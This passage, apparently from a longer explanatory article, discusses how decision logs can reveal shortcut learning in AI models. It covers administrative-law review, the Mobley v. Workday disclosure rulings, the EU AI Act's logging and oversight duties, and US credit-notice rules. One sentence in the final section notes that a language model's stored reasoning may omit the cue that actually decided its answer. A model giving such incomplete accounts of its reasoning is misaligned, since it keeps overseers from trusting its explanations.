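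Cobbe and colleagues recommend starting records even earlier, at the commissioning stage, and keeping them through model building, decision-making and investigation. For example, in the cost-based program that selected patients for extra help, a written justification for predicting spending would have given a doctor reasoning to challenge before training began.

Cobbe and colleagues base their approach on English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. Courts in this field generally ask whether the process was sound, not whether the outcome was right. One rule is that a decision-maker must consider all relevant information and no irrelevant information. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a reviewer can apply this rule to a model without understanding its inner workings, by examining the chosen inputs, the training data and the data entered for each decision.

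This would work well for the lender, because "proof of income" is a listed input. It would work badly for a chest X-ray model whose only listed input is the X-ray, because the chest drain and the scanner's traces are part of the image and aren't listed separately.

### Evidence that records expose shortcuts

The studies of the sepsis alert, the hip-fracture model and the Allegheny County scores all depended on stored records. In each case, people already had a question or knew of a fault, and the records helped them investigate it. None of the studies compared reviewers who had decision records with reviewers who didn't, so they cannot show how many more shortcuts people find with records or how much time records save. Cobbe and colleagues propose their framework without testing it.

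Regulators can demand records that outside researchers never see. Cobbe and colleagues mention that regulators investigated the Apple Card credit card after complaints that its algorithm gave men higher credit limits than women. New York's financial regulator reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. The investigation did not arise from a routine review of decisions, and it did not establish that the algorithm relied on a shortcut.

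Courts can order disclosure too, but a closely watched American case shows how little this may produce. In Mobley v. Workday, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software is more likely to reject people who are African American, disabled or over forty. On 29 May 2026, the court ruled on which evidence the company had to hand over. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, describe the main results:

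- Workday could withhold the data from its own bias tests. Its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege applied.
- Workday did not have to produce the data of people who had applied to its customers, because it had no legal right to obtain those data on demand.
- Workday did have to produce reports on its own workforce and documents related to its compliance as a federal contractor. It uses the same AI tools as its customers, so these could show what it knew about possible disparities.

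The second ruling depended on the contract, which gives each customer ownership of its own content, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). Maatman and colleagues report that some of those customers had meanwhile told the applicants to ask Workday for the data. An applicant who wants to test for a shortcut may therefore have to collect records from many employers, each of which holds only part of the evidence.

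The workforce reports are a poor substitute because they can show who got jobs at Workday, but not which words in an application changed a score. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* was still running in July 2026, when the judge refused Workday an early appeal, according to Law360's page on the case.

The first ruling may also affect what companies write down. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run bias tests under their lawyers' direction so that the results stay privileged. A company that follows this advice may still find and fix a shortcut, but outsiders will have more trouble proving that the shortcut existed.

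### Requirements in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires record-keeping for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring, and AI in products covered by the EU safety rules in Annex I, such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the main duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products.

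The Act separates providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, such as the banks and hospitals that use it.

| Article | Main requirement | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it logs events automatically throughout its lifetime | Provider |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Provider |
| 19 | Keep the logs for at least six months | Provider |
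| 26 | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep the logs for at least six months | Deployer |
| 86 | Explain certain decisions to the people they affect | Deployer |

The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system after release, but the Act mostly leaves their contents open. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked it. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* also notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A lender could therefore argue that logging times, scores and errors is enough, but nobody could repeat the payslip test with such a log.

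The six-month minimum for keeping logs is equally flexible. Under activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26*, providers and deployers need to keep only the logs they control, for a period that suits the system's purpose, and other laws can change the minimum.

Under *Article 14* of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the aim of human oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A later paragraph, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires that overseers be able to detect unexpected performance and stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of this bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. The clinical trials give some support to the first objection,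 since general warnings and training did not reliably stop people from following wrong advice.

A decision record offers a better test of oversight than a training certificate. If overseers almost never depart from the model, even on cases where their first judgment differed, their oversight has little effect. The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* similarly argues that organisational charts do not prove oversight. It recommends evidence that includes a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, what triggers an intervention and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

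The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer uses a high-risk system from Annex III to make a decision that significantly affects them. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right excludes systems for critical infrastructure and applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

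The start date of this right is less clear than that of the other duties. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), the Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not in the postponed sections. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed, so a deployer might argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027.

*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. But a single explanation would rarely expose a shortcut. The applicant in case 5 might learn that the proof of income counted against them, but could not compare its effect with that in the other seven cases.

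Older systems may be exempt from most of these duties for a long time. Under the 2026 regulation, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly. New copies of the same model are exempt too. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

### Sensitive data for bias checks

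To check whether photo users are disproportionately from one ethnic group, a lender needs to know its applicants' ethnicity. EU law treats this as sensitive data and restricts its use. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026, extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems and models, if the processing is strictly necessary. An accompanying recital cites scoring tools for public permits and licences as an example of systems that could unfairly exclude certain groups.

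The conditions require the organisation to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must protect the sensitive data, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The EU's data protection bodies had also wanted such processing to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review.

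These conditions protect applicants but make some reviews harder. An outside auditor may be unable to work with the data directly, and a lender that has deleted the data would have to collect them again to check the next version of its model. The article also permits deployers to look for bias but does not require it.

Partial data may not be enough for a useful comparison. Suppose the lender knows the ethnicity of 300 of 1,000 refused applicants, and 30 of those 300 belong to one minority. If 10% of refusals are mistaken, the lender would expect about three mistakes among the 30, but even six could easily be due to chance.

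### Requirements in the United States

In January 2025 the FDA, which regulates AI in medical devices, published draft guidance on managing these devices throughout their life, including their data, risks and user interface (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). According to Morrison Foerster (2025), the draft covers both what companies should submit to the FDA and how they should design, deploy and maintain their devices. The FDA later put the draft on its B-list, the lower-priority list of guidance it planned to finalise.

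The FDA's guidance on change-control plans is final. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, such a plan describes which changes a company will make to an AI device and how it will assess them. The FDA finalised a first version in December 2024, with a new section on version control (RAPS, 2024). The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

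A good plan could help with shortcuts, for example by committing a company to test every update on collapsed lungs without drains. But FDA guidance is not legally binding, and the plan describes the model, so a hospital would still need its own records to find out which version scored a particular patient and what the doctor did.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give refused credit applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

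This duty could expose a shortcut. In case 5, the model would have recommended approval without the photo, so an accurate notice would have to mention the photo. "Insufficient income" would sound more sensible but would be wrong. The applicant, and any credit analyst who checked the notice, would find the photo an odd reason.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees these rules, said in guidance on AI that lenders may not simply choose reasons from its sample forms if those reasons are inaccurate. Its earlier *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with algorithms too complex for lenders to identify the reasons for their decisions. The bureau withdrew that circular in May 2025. A year later it issued a new one making lenders fully responsible for accurate reasons even when they use such models, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB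 Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*. The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on these documents.

A lender still needs a sound way to work out the reasons for a decision. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the scores from attribution methods such as SHAP may not show whether changing an input, such as the photo, would change the decision. The lender can test this directly by rerunning the model with the photo changed.

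Another recent change may give lenders less reason to look for harmful cues. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. A lender whose model penalised photos, and thereby one ethnic group, would now face less legal risk under the regulation if it had not intended to discriminate.

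### What a log leaves out

A log records what the model received and what it recommended, but not why. Rerunning the model with changed fields can partly explain the recommendation, but only for the fields that someone thinks to change.

The reasons people give are also unreliable. The officers who wrote "income is sufficient" were sincere, but they had not noticed the photo, so their reason was only indirect evidence of the problem. An officer who followed the score could afterwards write "insufficient income" and believe it. Reviewers can check such reasons against the officers' other decisions. If the same officers approve bank-link applicants with the same incomes and debts as the applicants they rejected, income cannot be the whole explanation. A language model's stored reasoning needs similar checks, since it may omit the cue that determined the answer.

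A fixed menu of reasons makes overrides easy to group but has no option for a cue that nobody expected. A lender could ask for free text on its first few hundred overrides and build the menu from the answers, as in the skin audit.

Keeping records for longer makes them more useful but also riskier for the people they describe. Suppose a borrower stops paying after 14 months. If the lender deleted its logs after six months, it knows the loan failed but not what data the model received, so it cannot check whether photo users defaulted more often. European data protection law limits how long organisations may keep personal data, so the AI Act's six months is only a baseline for planning, as datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* explains. Cobbe and colleagues warn that detailed records could expose people if they leaked and might interest police or surveillance programmes. One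 compromise is to keep a random sample for longer, with names removed and access strictly controlled.

More data can also make a review harder. Cobbe and colleagues point out that reviewers may not be able to find what matters in a huge archive, and that an incomplete one can lead them to examine the wrong part of the process. They suggest that organisations decide who will need the information and then record what is relevant, accurate, proportionate and understandable for those people.

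Someone has to examine the logs to detect a shortcut, and nobody can read 100,000 of them closely. If the model has named inputs, software can do much of the checking. For a loan model with 40 fields, changing each field in 100,000 stored cases takes 4 million runs, or a little over an hour at a thousandth of a second per run. A credit analyst then reads a list of 40 average effects, one for each field. Income and debt should be near the top, and proof of income should not. The same program would not find a scanner trace or chest drain in an X-ray unless someone had first recorded it as a separate field.
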